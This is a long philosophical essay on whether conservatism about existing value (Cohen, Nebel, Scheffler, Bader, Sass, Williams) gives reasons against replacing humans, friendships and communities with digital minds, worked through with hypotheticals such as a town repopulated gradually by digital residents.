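For Cohen, to appreciate a thing's particular value is to value it as the thing it is, and not only for the goodness it contains. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (Chappell, 2008) quotes his example of someone who happily replaces a Tintoretto with a slightly better Picasso. This person may have valued the Tintoretto but did not cherish it, and treated it as a mere vessel for beauty. Nobody can resolve to cherish a thing only until something better comes along, though one can sensibly resolve to value it that way.

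Personal value depends on a thing's special relation to someone. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, mentions that Cohen was attached to a favourite pencil eraser he didn't think especially valuable. Nora's attachment to Tomas is far more serious, but his value to her is personal in the same way, so it gives the planner little reason of her own to keep him.

The third idea is that people must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their own aims. Cohen called the wish to master everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", but he thought the subject too deep to explore in his paper. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson develops the idea into an attitude of gratitude towards the world as it is. He argues that people who see nothing outside their own will as worth affirming end up with no reason to want anything. He also cites Michael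 Sandel's objection that genetic engineering makes parents see a child as their product when they should accept the child as a gift.

This idea is a stronger objection to designing successors trait by trait, as Shiller proposes, than to having successors at all. It is also hard to apply, because McPherson agrees that people should fight the evils in the given world. Shiller would count cruelty and disease among these evils, and could add that removing them from the next generation of minds is a way to fight them. Particular value is more promising for opponents of replacement, because anyone, including the planner, can recognise it.

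### Keeping things because they exist

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, turns Cohen's main idea into a principle called existential conservatism. If an existing thing is noninstrumentally valuable, meaning valuable apart from its consequences, there is reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Cohen wrote of intrinsic value, but Nebel wants to include things like a dress that is valuable because Princess Diana wore it. Both accept that other considerations can outweigh the reason to preserve something.

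Cohen bases his argument for the principle on respect. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value has no reason to regret losing a statue if a better one takes its place. Such a person treats the statue as a means of keeping the total high. Nebel agrees that this is a mistake, but he doesn't think avoiding it makes anyone a conservative. Suppose you lose one of Diana's dresses in the process of acquiring another that is just as valuable in the same way. You may care about such dresses for their own sake and still have no special reason for regret. Quigley describes a similar example from Samuel Scheffler, in which a painter called Jill cares about making new pictures but not about how much beauty the world contains. She doesn't particularly care about preserving pictures either, so she isn't at all conservative, even though she values paintings themselves rather than the amount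 of value in the world.

Nebel also thinks the principle covers too many things. Sandcastles and chalk drawings on a pavement are valuable, but nobody has reason to make them last as long as possible. If Cohen replied that a permanent chalk drawing would be less valuable, he would be letting the drawing disappear for the sake of its value, which is what he accuses his opponents of doing. Sensory pleasures are also valuable, but nobody has reason to hold on to one when a better one is available.

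Lost things raise the opposite problem, because existential conservatism gives no reason to recover what no longer exists, such as the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. If people had a counterfeit by Averroes instead, the principle would favour keeping it, even if destroying it would bring back the original. Nebel also imagines All Souls admitting undergraduates, hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becoming a Christian rock record label. If the fellows could undo these changes the next day, a conservative should presumably want them to, but the principle favours keeping the college as it has become.

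Nebel doesn't consider these problems decisive. O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, proposes a case that supports Cohen against many rival views, at least for people who share his attitude. Quigley's simplified version compares two possible histories of the universe. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the second, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, but is destroyed only in the first. Anyone who prefers the second, with no personal stake in either, seems to think that destruction is bad in itself. Quigley grants that some people have this intuition, but doubts that anything so abstract explains the ordinary loyalty nearly everyone feels to what they have.

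### Keeping things because people value them

Scheffler argues that people have reason to preserve something worth valuing because they value it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Nebel calls this view attitudinal conservatism. For Scheffler, valuing a thing involves being attached to it, and people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. Since nobody is acquainted with what does not yet exist, Nora can value her friendship with Tomas but not a possible replacement for it.

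This handles the earlier cases better. People value a chalk drawing partly because the rain will wash it away, so they have no reason to make it permanent. They are attached to kinds of pleasure rather than to particular pleasant sensations. The fellows of All Souls would stay attached to the old college for some time before coming to value the record label, if they ever did.

Nebel mainly objects that the view protects too little. He doesn't value opera, Slavic literature or other people's children, but it would be wrong of him to let them perish when he could easily prevent it. Scheffler could reply that losing them would harm the people who do value them. But suppose you lost something you valued, came to value its replacement even more, and ended up slightly better off. Nebel thinks he should still have saved the original for you. Harm to admirers also doesn't explain why anyone should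 save a great work of art, or an ecosystem, that nobody has ever appreciated.

The requirement of acquaintance is also a problem, because it implies that people cannot value untouched wilderness on a distant planet, though they seem to have reason not to destroy it. People also value parts of their heritage that disappeared before they were born. If thinking about vanished things can give them reason to restore those things, thinking about imaginary things should give them reason to create them.

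Quigley accepts that consequence. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a slightly better one she has never thought about. Attachment depends on familiarity, and the things people are familiar with usually, but not always, exist already. An engineer who had spent twenty years imagining a particular digital society could also be attached to it, and would then have a conservative's reason to build it.

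### Keeping things for their own good

Nebel's own version begins with an explanation of what is wrong with swapping. Nebel thinks each person's good is a separate quantity, and that one person's gain does not give back what another has lost. Many utilitarians instead think of goodness as a single kind of quantity, like mass, that lives contain in larger or smaller amounts. On their view, replacing one life with an equally good one loses no goodness, just as replacing a three-gram object with another three-gram object loses no mass.

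He distinguishes two kinds of value. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake. The dignity that Kantians attribute to people is an example. Status-value is not an amount to be increased. A thing *has a good* if events can be better or worse for it. A thing can have a good without having status-value, as the Nazi Party does.

Object-affecting conservatism combines the two. On this view, if a thing has status-value, there is reason to preserve it when and because preserving it is good for it, even if its replacement would be at least as worth caring about for its own sake.

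Nebel applies this to friendship. Breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship, and ending the friendship is worse for it. Nebel compares whole histories, so ending a friendship can be bad for it even though it no longer exists afterward. Many philosophers explain in the same way why death is bad for the person who dies. If Nora and Tomas's friendship could last thirty years or forty, forty would usually make it a better friendship, taken as a whole. The planner who ends it at thirty deprives it of that better history.

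Creating a friendship, by contrast, doesn't benefit it. If two digital minds never meet, no friendship exists for which this is worse, so bringing them together doesn't make any friendship better off than it would have been. When the planner destroys one friendship to create another, she harms the first, and creating the second cannot make up for that harm because it doesn't benefit the second. Once the digital friendship exists, things can go well or badly for it, and its members have reason to look after it. Nebel relies here on the principle, which many philosophers accept about people, that existing cannot be better for someone than never having existed.

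The principle also deals with several cases that troubled Cohen and Scheffler. Erasing a chalk drawing before the artist meant it to fade may be bad for the drawing, though it might not benefit from lasting forever. Pleasure has no good of its own, because it matters for the sake of whoever feels it. A distant wilderness can have a good of its own even if no one is acquainted with it.

It is less clear that a friendship has a good apart from the good of the friends. If Nora and Tomas both got tired of their Sundays and would be happier without them, it would be very odd to tell them to carry on for the friendship's sake. Nebel could compare the friendship to a conversation, which gains nothing by continuing past its proper end. But the proper end of a friendship seems to depend on what the friends need and want. A sceptic might conclude that only Nora and Tomas are worth caring about for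 their own sakes. Nebel's principle is compatible with this narrower view. It would then protect the two friends directly and their friendship only through them.

### A friendship, a town and a species

If the planner considers cutting the power to Nora and Tomas's houses, existential conservatism gives her a reason not to, because their friendship exists and is valuable apart from its effects. Object-affecting conservatism also gives her a reason if friendships have status-value. Attitudinal conservatism gives a reason to Nora and Tomas, who value the friendship, and to the planner only if she also values it. If replacement is gradual and the two friends die of old age, these principles give her at most a reason to help them live longer.

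A town or a college normally outlives its members, so gradual replacement could threaten it even if nobody dies early. Suppose All Souls elected digital fellows one by one until no humans were left. If the newcomers kept up its customs and scholarship, an existential conservative could reasonably hold that the college had survived, as it survived the deaths of all its earlier fellows. If they were better scholars, the change might even be good for the college. An attitudinal conservative would have to ask what the human fellows valued, some of whom might feel that the place they loved had gone. Conservatives have a much clearer reason to oppose closing a college or emptying a town than slowly changing who belongs to it.

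Humanity is the hardest of the three. An existential conservative can say that humanity exists and has value beyond its usefulness, so it should not give way to something merely better. Chappell reports a suggestion from a workshop with Cohen that one rosebush could harmlessly replace another of equal beauty, but that replacing the whole garden seems to involve more of a loss. Gradually replacing humanity might be similar, with each human who dies and leaves a digital successor like a single replaced rosebush, until no humans are left.

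Scheffler (2018) takes the attitudinal side in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, arguing that what people already value gives them strong reasons to want human generations to continue. But successionists who have never valued humanity lack these particular reasons, even if everyone else has them. Object-affecting conservatism has a different problem. It can protect the species only if humanity is worth caring about for its own sake and has a good beyond the good of individual humans. Nebel is sympathetic to broad views of what has a good but doesn't insist on them. If only people and other sentient beings count, humanity could dwindle to nothing without going against the principle.

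### When the reason applies, and how much it weighs

A conservative does not object to choosing the better of two things before either exists. Chappell distinguishes passing up a value from giving one up. People can reasonably choose a better-paid job over one that would bring them more friends, but giving up a friend for money is quite different. He likewise expects that a conservative would not object to a history in which something more valuable had existed from the start. On that reasoning, nobody has cause to regret that humans evolved, or to think it would have been worse if better minds had appeared instead.

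Future things can also have a claim to be kept. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, Bader (2013) explains that Cohen counts a thing as "existing" if it will exist whichever of the available options people choose, even if it doesn't exist yet. A cathedral that will certainly be finished next year is therefore already protected against a plan to demolish it in a century. The girl who might be born in 2300 is not, because her existence depends on the choice between human and digital successors.

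Bader points out that Cohen's conservatism sometimes requires people to preserve a valuable thing actively, not just to avoid destroying it. What this implies for gradual replacement depends on whether a conservative wants to preserve humanity or each existing human being. A generation that has no children fails to preserve humanity, just as a college that never mends its chapel's roof fails to preserve the chapel. But that generation does not fail to preserve any existing person, and the reason to preserve existing people is a reason to provide medicine, not to have children. Even a conservative about humanity need not think that any particular couple must have a child, since parenthood is a lot to ask of them for the sake of the species.

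Bader gives a formula for the strength of the reason to keep an existing thing. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its possible replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that conservatism gives the existing thing. Replacement is justified only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*). If a friendship has a value of 100 and an extra weight of 20, its replacement must have a value of more than 120.

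Cohen doesn't specify how much extra weight to give valuable things that already exist. Bader observes that how this weight grows with a thing's value also matters. If every valuable thing gets the same extra weight, conservatism favours saving many small things, such as ordinary friendships, over a few great ones with the same total value. If the extra weight grows faster than the value, conservatism favours saving the few great things, such as cathedrals.

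All this may matter little to the replacement argument, because Cohen's cases concern replacements that are only slightly better, while defenders of replacement promise something vastly better. For illustration, Quigley imagines a reasonable conservative who multiplies the value of familiar things by 1.2, and an indefensibly extreme one who multiplies it by three. Neither bias would make much difference if the choice were between one human friendship and 120 digital ones, as in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example.

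Object-affecting conservatism gives more reason to turn down a large gain, though not because its bias is larger. Nebel holds that caring about friendships for their own sake gives nobody a reason to bring more of them into existence. The 120 possible friendships therefore don't outweigh Nora and Tomas's just because there are more of them. There could still be another reason to create them, as Shiller's principle about benefiting future generations implies. Nebel's argument also means that concern for possible human children, for their own sakes, gives nobody a reason to have them. His principle therefore protects existing people very well but offers little help to anyone who wants humans to keep being born.

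### Consequentialist replies

Someone at the workshop Chappell describes objected to Cohen that if it is reasonable to keep the less valuable thing, some feature must make it reasonable, such as the thing's existence or its history with us. A consequentialist can count this feature as additional value, which would make the thing we should keep the more valuable one. Chappell suggests that Cohen could reply that he and his opponents disagree about how to respond to value, not about how much there is.

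Chappell also questions whether existence is the relevant feature. Few people feel any urge to cherish valuable things that are too far away ever to affect us, and few would feel regret if God told them that he had replaced those things with better ones. This suggests that the relevant feature is some connection to us. He then considers a harder case, an Antarctic lake that has been frozen for thousands of years. It seems repugnant to irradiate its unknown organisms to make them more interesting, even though nobody had any connection with them before. Perhaps interfering with the lake creates the connection.

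Chappell is tempted to explain the bias as personal attachment. People who love someone don't wish for a world where they had even better relationships with others, and this may be more a fortunate distortion of their preferences than an insight into value. He mentions that Peter Singer suspects all such intuitions merely reflect human biases.

Quigley defends conservatism on much the same grounds. People become attached to what they live with, and losing it hurts them. The tendency to form attachments is itself worth having, since people who are always looking for improvements are likely to be miserable. A consequentialist can take both facts into account, so Quigley sees no conflict between conservatism and producing the most value.

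If conservatism amounts to no more than this, it gives the planner little reason to stop. She should count Nora's and Tomas's distress among the harms of cutting the power, but the digital pair's gains could easily outweigh it. Gradual replacement would do even less harm, because it breaks few attachments that death would not have broken anyway. Anyone who thinks the planner would wrong the two friends even if she counted their distress correctly needs a different explanation of why.

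*Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) gives consequentialists another way to explain Cohen's cases. A thing's history can add to its value, as it does for the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The old traditions of All Souls may be valuable in themselves and good for morale. A consequentialist who counts all of this could often keep the old thing because it is better than its replacement. She would give it up once a replacement was better, a simple test that conservatives lack. On this account, Nora and Tomas's thirty years of dinners add value to what they have, but the digital pair could eventually have a longer history.

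Sass raises this reply himself and answers that the reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than the reason to create it. Suppose the reason to preserve a cathedral has a strength of 98, the reason to build an equally fine one 90, and the reason to build a theme park 95. A town that already has the cathedral should keep it, even though a town with neither should build the theme park. Sass stipulates that the new cathedral would be just as historically significant by the time the theme park opened, so history alone cannot explain the difference. If the same numbers applied to humans and digital minds, someone starting with an empty planet might have reason to fill it with digital minds, while someone living among humans would have reason to keep the humans.

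Sass explains the difference by respect for a shared cultural heritage. Tearing down a war memorial to build a theme park insults the dead, whereas never building the memorial may not. This seems right about memorials, but it limits the argument's force against replacement. Sass sets friends and loved ones aside because he wants reasons that everybody shares, and a friendship between two neighbours is hardly part of a town's heritage. Humanity's heritage as a whole is a better basis for objecting to replacement, but digital minds could look after the cathedral, read the inscriptions on the memorial and know more about the war than any human resident. Respect for heritage requires somebody to look after it, and Sass's argument does not show that they must be human.

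### Once the successors exist

Conservatism protects whatever exists, which would eventually include humanity's successors. Bader sees this as a serious problem for Cohen's version. Suppose that a human town has a value of 100, a digital town would have a value of 115, and any existing town gets an extra 20. A planner should keep the human town, because 120 is more than 115. If she replaces it anyway, the digital town gains the extra 20 and is worth 135, so people who should have dreaded the replacement should now be glad of it.

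With the same numbers, a mistake can also become permanent. Suppose a still better digital town, worth 125, had been possible. The planner should have chosen it, since 125 is more than the human town's 120. But if she has already built the town worth 115, she should keep it, because it now counts for 135, which is more than 125. Bader concludes that Cohen went wrong by giving existing things extra value, and that a more promising approach is to say they have a status that people must respect. On that view, a planner who destroyed the human town would fail to respect it, and the digital minds' later claim to respect would not cancel that wrong.

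Participants in the workshop with Cohen made a similar distinction between past and future. People today may be glad that the pyramids exist, but nobody should have tolerated the slavery that the participants believed had built them. Digital minds could likewise be glad to exist while admitting that the humans who died to make room for them suffered a terrible injustice.

A few surviving humans might want their world back. Cohen's principle would favour the digital world, and he regarded this kind of result as a weakness of the principle. Nebel thinks there can be reason to restore what people have lost, but allows that it may sometimes be better to keep the successor. Quigley objects that Nebel's examples are too easy, since a counterfeit *Poetics* and a record label are plainly worse than the originals. If the replacement is just as good, it has status-value too, and destroying it would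 harm something that exists. Quigley thinks attachment explains both why people wish to restore things and why that wish fades. The survivors would have a strong reason to want the human world back, but their digital neighbours, who had never known it, would have much less reason.

The same principles apply among digital minds. A conservative who thinks Tomas should not be replaced by a slightly better friend must also think that an operator should not replace the bass singer with a newer edition.

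## Communities and humanity as objects of attachment

The choir where Lena met the bass singer could replace him, and in time every other member, and still be the same choir. Somebody could likewise take Tomas's place on the town council. But a friendship can't survive the replacement of a friend, so nobody could take his place in Nora's life. If digital minds can fill places in groups like the choir and the council, gradual replacement might leave many communities intact.

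### What a community is

People who take the same bus every morning are a community only if they also do things together that they expect to repeat, and regard one another as belonging. Most communities also have institutions, such as a choir committee or a council, and memories of a common past that members pass on to newcomers. Recognition matters as much as any of these. A man may live in Nora's town for ten years and know all its songs, but he doesn't belong if nobody greets him or would miss him.

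People get things from a community that they don't get from friendship. Nora knows perhaps thirty people well, but hundreds understand her dialect, come to the lantern festival, and would notice if her curtains stayed closed. She also belongs to something that began before she was born and that she expects to outlast her.

Only its present members can enjoy a community, but it does not belong to them alone. If it did, they could dissolve it whenever they all wished, as two friends can end a friendship. But if the last speakers of a dialect decided not to teach it, they would be giving up something that earlier speakers had handed to them in the hope that they would pass it on. A community is also not the same as its tradition. If Nora's town emptied and a museum kept its costumes, recipes and a recording of every song, the tradition would survive in some form, but the community would be gone.

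A community seems to need both living members and some link between them and earlier members. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each human generation starts from scratch, unaware that the last one existed. Frick thinks that the species survives in this case but that much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Similarly, a town whose residents forgot everything once a generation would be a series of different towns on the same site.

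Finneron-Burns also compares humanity with a forest. People have to plant new trees to preserve a forest, because every tree dies, whereas they can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without making more sphinxes. A town likewise needs new residents to survive, because its current ones will die.

### Whether people love humanity

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler claims that people typically love humanity. His argument starts from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody in the story has to die early, so it resembles gradual replacement, except that no digital minds take humanity's place. Scheffler thinks most people would still find this unbearably depressing, partly because activities such as cancer research would lose their point. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, explain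 that he doesn't think this accounts for all of the distress. People would hardly devote their lives to work whose benefits come after their deaths unless they already cared whether anyone would be there to benefit. Scheffler takes this care to be a form of love for the continuing chain of human generations. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, likewise emphasizes people's attachment to humanity rather than what they contribute to it.

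Love for humanity has a single object, just as someone can love her town without liking everybody in it. It can't be the kind of love that Nora has for Tomas, because nobody can form a personal relationship with people who will live long after her death, as Scheffler accepts in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*. It also doesn't have to be a love of every human being, which Naar distinguishes from selective, personal love. R. J. Wallace, replying to Scheffler in the journal *Inquiry*, argues that reasons of love for humanity are not reasons to be concerned directly about individual future people.

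Wallace thinks this single thing is humanity in an "enriched" sense, a species that has historically sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings. Two thought experiments support this reading over a purely biological one. Crocker's *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (2021) imagines aliens kidnapping the residents of Calgary and raising their descendants without any knowledge of human culture. We might wish these descendants well and send them parcels, but they would share none of our projects. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and suspects that many people would say humanity had ended even though human bodies lived on.

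Crocker also imagines the reverse case, in which space aliens crash-land among the last old people of James's novel, enthusiastically take up human culture, and are soon debating with them whether Hamlet was truly mad. One alien helps a man named Bob enlarge his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the humans might still regret the end of their species, but less than they would if their culture were ending with it.

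Their regret suggests that people care about the species itself as well as what it has sustained. Scheffler approvingly quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who confessed to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" that humanity's "great biological and spiritual adventure" should go on. Bennett wanted the adventure to continue among descendants of the people around him, not just among any creatures that fitted a description of humans.

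The evidence here consists of philosophers' guesses about how people would feel, and distress at extinction could have other causes, such as pity for the last generation or dread of a lonely old age. It is easier to accept the qualified claim that many people care directly about humanity's survival and flourishing, and that this concern resembles love in that threats to humanity distress them and they are reluctant to take a substitute.

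Whether they are right to feel this way is a separate question. In a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves objects that Scheffler may only have replaced the question "Why worry about future generations?" with "Why love humanity?" Meijers and Wolters doubt that anyone can answer the new question without some moral commitment.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick argues that we have reason to ensure humanity's survival because humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He contrasts this reason, which doesn't require there to be as many people as possible, with that of maximising the number of happy lives. If he is right, even a successionist who feels nothing for humanity has a reason to sustain it.

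When Frick explains what is special about humanity, he mentions complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, scientific knowledge and a sense of history. Digital minds could have all of these. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity consists in such capacities, it could continue without humans. Some writers welcome this. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord says his use of the word should cover any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to.

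Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, because people value the kinship they feel with their own kind. On her account, digital successors would not be part of humanity however much they achieved. She adds that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. This goes too far, even for someone who feels the kinship strongly, because people can believe that humanity has ended and still be glad about who came next. Bob, for example, would surely rather leave his bottle caps to the alien than to an empty planet.

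### A town replaced one by one

Nora's town has 900 residents, who have stopped having children. Every year 15 of them die, and 15 digital minds replace them. The newcomers start out ignorant and grow up among the older residents. They learn the dialect, carry lanterns at the festival in robot bodies, and make friends with humans and with each other. After thirty years half the town is digital, and after sixty the last human has died.

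In another version, all 900 humans take good jobs elsewhere and scatter. The next morning, 900 digital minds begin their lives in the empty town. They have a perfect archive of its language, songs and council minutes, and they hold the lantern festival on the usual date.

Nobody kills anyone in either version, and both end with the same number of digital residents speaking the same dialect. Yet the community seems to survive the slow change, while the sudden change seems to replace it with a new community that imitates it. At best, the new community is a revival of the old one, like a folk dance reconstructed from books.

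Gradual replacement differs from sudden replacement because old and new residents spend time together, not because the newcomers arrive one at a time. If a digital mind replaced a human every ten minutes, the whole town would change over in six and a quarter days, and the result would be much closer to the sudden version. Lena knows the third verse of the festival song because Nora sang it to her and told her she had the tune wrong. After Nora's death, Lena misses her and tells younger neighbours what she was like. A resident of the suddenly replaced town might know more facts about Nora, but he would know them as a historian does, without having met her.

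Over sixty years, the older residents can also accept or refuse the newcomers. If they seated digital minds apart at the festival and never taught them the dialect, the town would contain two communities, and the human one would end when its last member died. Residents of towns accept or refuse human immigrants in much the same way.

A sceptic might say that a slow change only hides the loss, and that at ninety Nora might look round the festival and feel that her people had gone. Wallace lends this worry some support, observing that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on the limits of human biology, and that changing those limits too dramatically could take away the activities' value. For example, a harvest supper might mean little to residents who never eat, and an annual visit to the graveyard might mean little to residents who don't age.

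These would be real changes, but human communities go through similar ones. City churches hold harvest suppers for people who have never worked in a field. The digital residents might keep the supper to honour those who taught it to them, and add a festival to mark the year the power failed. But if they dropped the song, the supper and the dialect within a month of the last funeral, it would be fair to suspect that they had only been humouring the old people.

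So digital minds could continue a human community if they lived in it long enough with the people who were there before them. It is less clear that they could continue humanity. If every town on Earth changed as slowly as Nora's, each community might survive while humanity, as Finneron-Burns defines it, ended. Bennett's adventure would end too, unless minds that humans had raised and taught counted as their descendants. Someone who mainly loved the culture would lose much less. On Wallace's account, the successors would inherit what humanity had sustained, but humanity is still a species, and they would not obviously belong to it. Humanity is also less of a community than the town. Most of its members will never meet, and they share no language or festival, so successors could join it only through the smaller groups within it.

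How bad this would be may depend on what the last humans care about. Handfield, in a paper on how the species should end, argues that the main reasons for prolonging it are partial ones, which will arise from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. The end of the human line would be a serious loss to Nora's generation if they long for human grandchildren to sing the festival song, but a small one if they are content for Lena to sing it. Handfield also thinks the impartial reasons will probably come to favour hastening the end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons.

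### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But they also propose artificial successors if a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, makes extinction very likely.

Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a gravely ill girl plans for a robot to take her daughter's place. The robot studies the girl to reproduce her manner and attitudes. A humanoid robot would likewise observe a particular person and learn their posture, voice, tastes, knowledge and affections. Robots would gradually replace some people, and other robots would help the last survivors find suitable copies. Designers would leave out antisocial tendencies, but human culture as a whole would carry on through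 the copies.

Lavazza and Vilaça think that such robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, but argue that the robots would still preserve part of the value that extinction would otherwise destroy. For example, a robot might accept damage to itself for another's sake, and the robots might one day restart biological life.

Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper, calls the plan a form of insurance. Erler worries first that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, though he grants that it could be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. His deeper doubt is about how much good the plan would do. Unconscious successors might have some goods, possibly including valuable relationships, if those goods don't depend on experience. But Erler thinks few people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if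 they wrote a great novel in that state. Crocker similarly holds that if AI took over human culture, its worth as a successor would depend almost entirely on whether artificial consciousness is possible.

Erler seems right, and communities make the point especially clear. If unconscious copies of Nora and her neighbours carried their lanterns down the hill every autumn, the town would again be like the museum, because no one would enjoy the festival or feel at home there.

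Conscious copies would be far better, but they might still not recreate the town. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that anyone could build billions of sophisticated robots, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. They mention favouring the young and excluding criminals as possible rules, and would like an algorithm to guide the choice. If it picked 200 of the town's 900 residents for their individual merits, it might copy Tomas and not Nora, or nine tenors and no bass. Preserving communities would require choosing groups of people who already belonged together.

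The argument for insurance gives little support to replacing humans who could otherwise carry on. A childless couple may be glad to leave their house to a friend when they die, since it would fall down if nobody lived there, but that gives them no reason to move out early.

### Whether loyalty to humanity is a prejudice

Shiller asks readers to set aside their attachment to their own species, as they would set aside partiality for their own race. The best-known defence of that attachment is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Williams argues that people can favour humans without believing that humans matter most to the universe. In his view, there is no cosmic standpoint from which anything matters or fails to matter. Humans are simply more important to us, which he finds unsurprising.

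Williams then argues that this attitude has a different structure from racism. Few racists thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason for anything. When challenged, they made false claims about intelligence or character, and those claims helped to keep them in power. But people do treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason. If they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they mobilise whatever help they can without needing to know anything about the victims' abilities. Williams admits that this doesn't prove the attitude innocent, since a critic could say that it merely shows how deep the prejudice goes.

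Grau, who defends Bernard Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports Julian Savulescu's complaints that Williams underestimates how much favoring humans resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* add that opponents of human privilege can also judge from a human standpoint, so they don't need a cosmic one. The notes conclude that if humanism is a form of group loyalty, we still have to ask which group loyalties are acceptable.

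The difference in structure is indeed a weak defence. A racist who gave up every false claim about other races and said only that he preferred his own would hardly have improved. What loyal people do to outsiders matters more, as does whether they could defend it to those outsiders. Digital minds differ here from the animals that Williams mostly has in mind. He says that the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, because no animal can argue back. He adds that a white man who took that view of people of other races would already be prejudiced. Lena can argue back, as could the intelligent visitors from space whom Williams imagines. He warns that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem.

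Williams's visitors are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence makes societies unstable, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their customs. Humans divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters' slogan is "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity against assimilation. He argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea people already have, though they rarely need to put it into words because no other creature on Earth can appeal to a species loyalty of its own.

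Williams then considers a harder version of the case, in which the visitors conclude, after careful study, that nothing will improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Collaborators who object can't be sure their objection isn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

This is an effective reply to anyone who asks people to discard every attachment before judging whether they should be replaced, but it overlooks a middle position. A human could tell the visitors that killing people who have done no wrong violates their rights. If the visitors accept that principle for themselves, she can refuse to go on grounds that both sides share.

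The story also involves outsiders imposing their will, which gradual replacement might not. Loyalty to humanity could have the same limits as loyalty to a language. A Basque speaker is entitled to teach her children Basque, raise money for schools and grieve if the language dies, but not to force her grandchildren to speak it or forbid the neighbours to speak Spanish.

Williams observes that many people object to group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. The humans in Nora's town would move from the first position to the second. In the fifth year, they outnumber digital minds 825 to 75, and if they organised to "stand up for human beings", they would probably be keeping the digital minds off the council. In the fifty-fifth year, the numbers are reversed, and humans using the same slogan might be asking for the doctor's surgery to stay open.

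### Digital minds who have joined

Shulman and Bostrom consider two defences of special treatment for humans. The first appeals to agent-relative reasons, which might entitle a community or species to favour its own members over equally deserving outsiders, as states do when they are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that people once used similar views, now discredited, to justify oppressing other groups, and they ask whether discriminating against digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. The second defence appeals to differences between humans and digital minds. They allow that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so treating them differently from humans need not be unfair. This defence would not apply to a digital mind very like a human one.

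According to the second defence, people may give more consideration to those who are closely integrated into their communities and social lives. This avoids favouring anyone merely for being human, but Shulman and Bostrom note that it would also cover digital minds who had become part of society, for instance as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants. People might have closer ties with these minds than with human strangers on the other side of the world.

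Opponents of replacement therefore have to decide whether looking after their own means looking after their community or humanity. If the planner had enough electricity either to keep Lena running or to heat the house of a human stranger abroad, loyalty to the town would favour Lena, and loyalty to humanity would favour the stranger. Someone could feel both loyalties, as people do towards their families and countries, but could not then use loyalty to the town to show that humans always come before digital minds.

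Having a job is weak evidence of belonging, however. A digital assistant who arranges meetings for an office she knows nothing else about may be no more a member of it than the engineer who services the photocopier once a year. But a town can also wrongly refuse to recognize someone as a member. Prosperous households have often treated their cooks and cleaners as outsiders, which kept those workers from asking for a share of anything. A digital mind who has kept a town's water running for twenty years has a claim to belong there, even if nobody has invited her to the town festival.

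Belonging takes time, so this kind of claim would not grow as fast as a digital population could. A thousand newly created minds would have no history with the town. Copies of an existing member would be harder to turn away. If an operator made a thousand copies of Lena overnight, every one of them would remember Nora correcting her third verse, and the choir would have to decide whether to treat them as existing members or new applicants.

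## The ending of existing bonds as a separate harm

If the planner cuts the power and Nora and Tomas both die, she ends two lives and one friendship. An opponent of forced replacement might want to count the end of the friendship as a harm in addition to the deaths. Whether it is an additional harm depends on how much of that loss is already counted in the harm of the two deaths.

### Three losses

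If only Tomas dies, he loses the rest of his life, Nora grieves, and their friendship ends. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) gives the most widely accepted account of what Tomas loses, which is that death harms a person to the extent that their life would have been better if they had not died then.

Suppose that Nora and Tomas each had ten years left, that each year would have been worth 10 to the person living it, and that 3 of the 10 would have come from their friendship. If Tomas dies, he loses 100. Nora loses 30 over ten years without him, and perhaps another 15 from the pain of grief, so the total loss is 145. That total already includes the friendship's value of 30 to each of them, so a planner who added another 60 for the friendship would count it twice. If both friends die, nobody grieves, and their lost futures come to 200,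 which again includes the 60.

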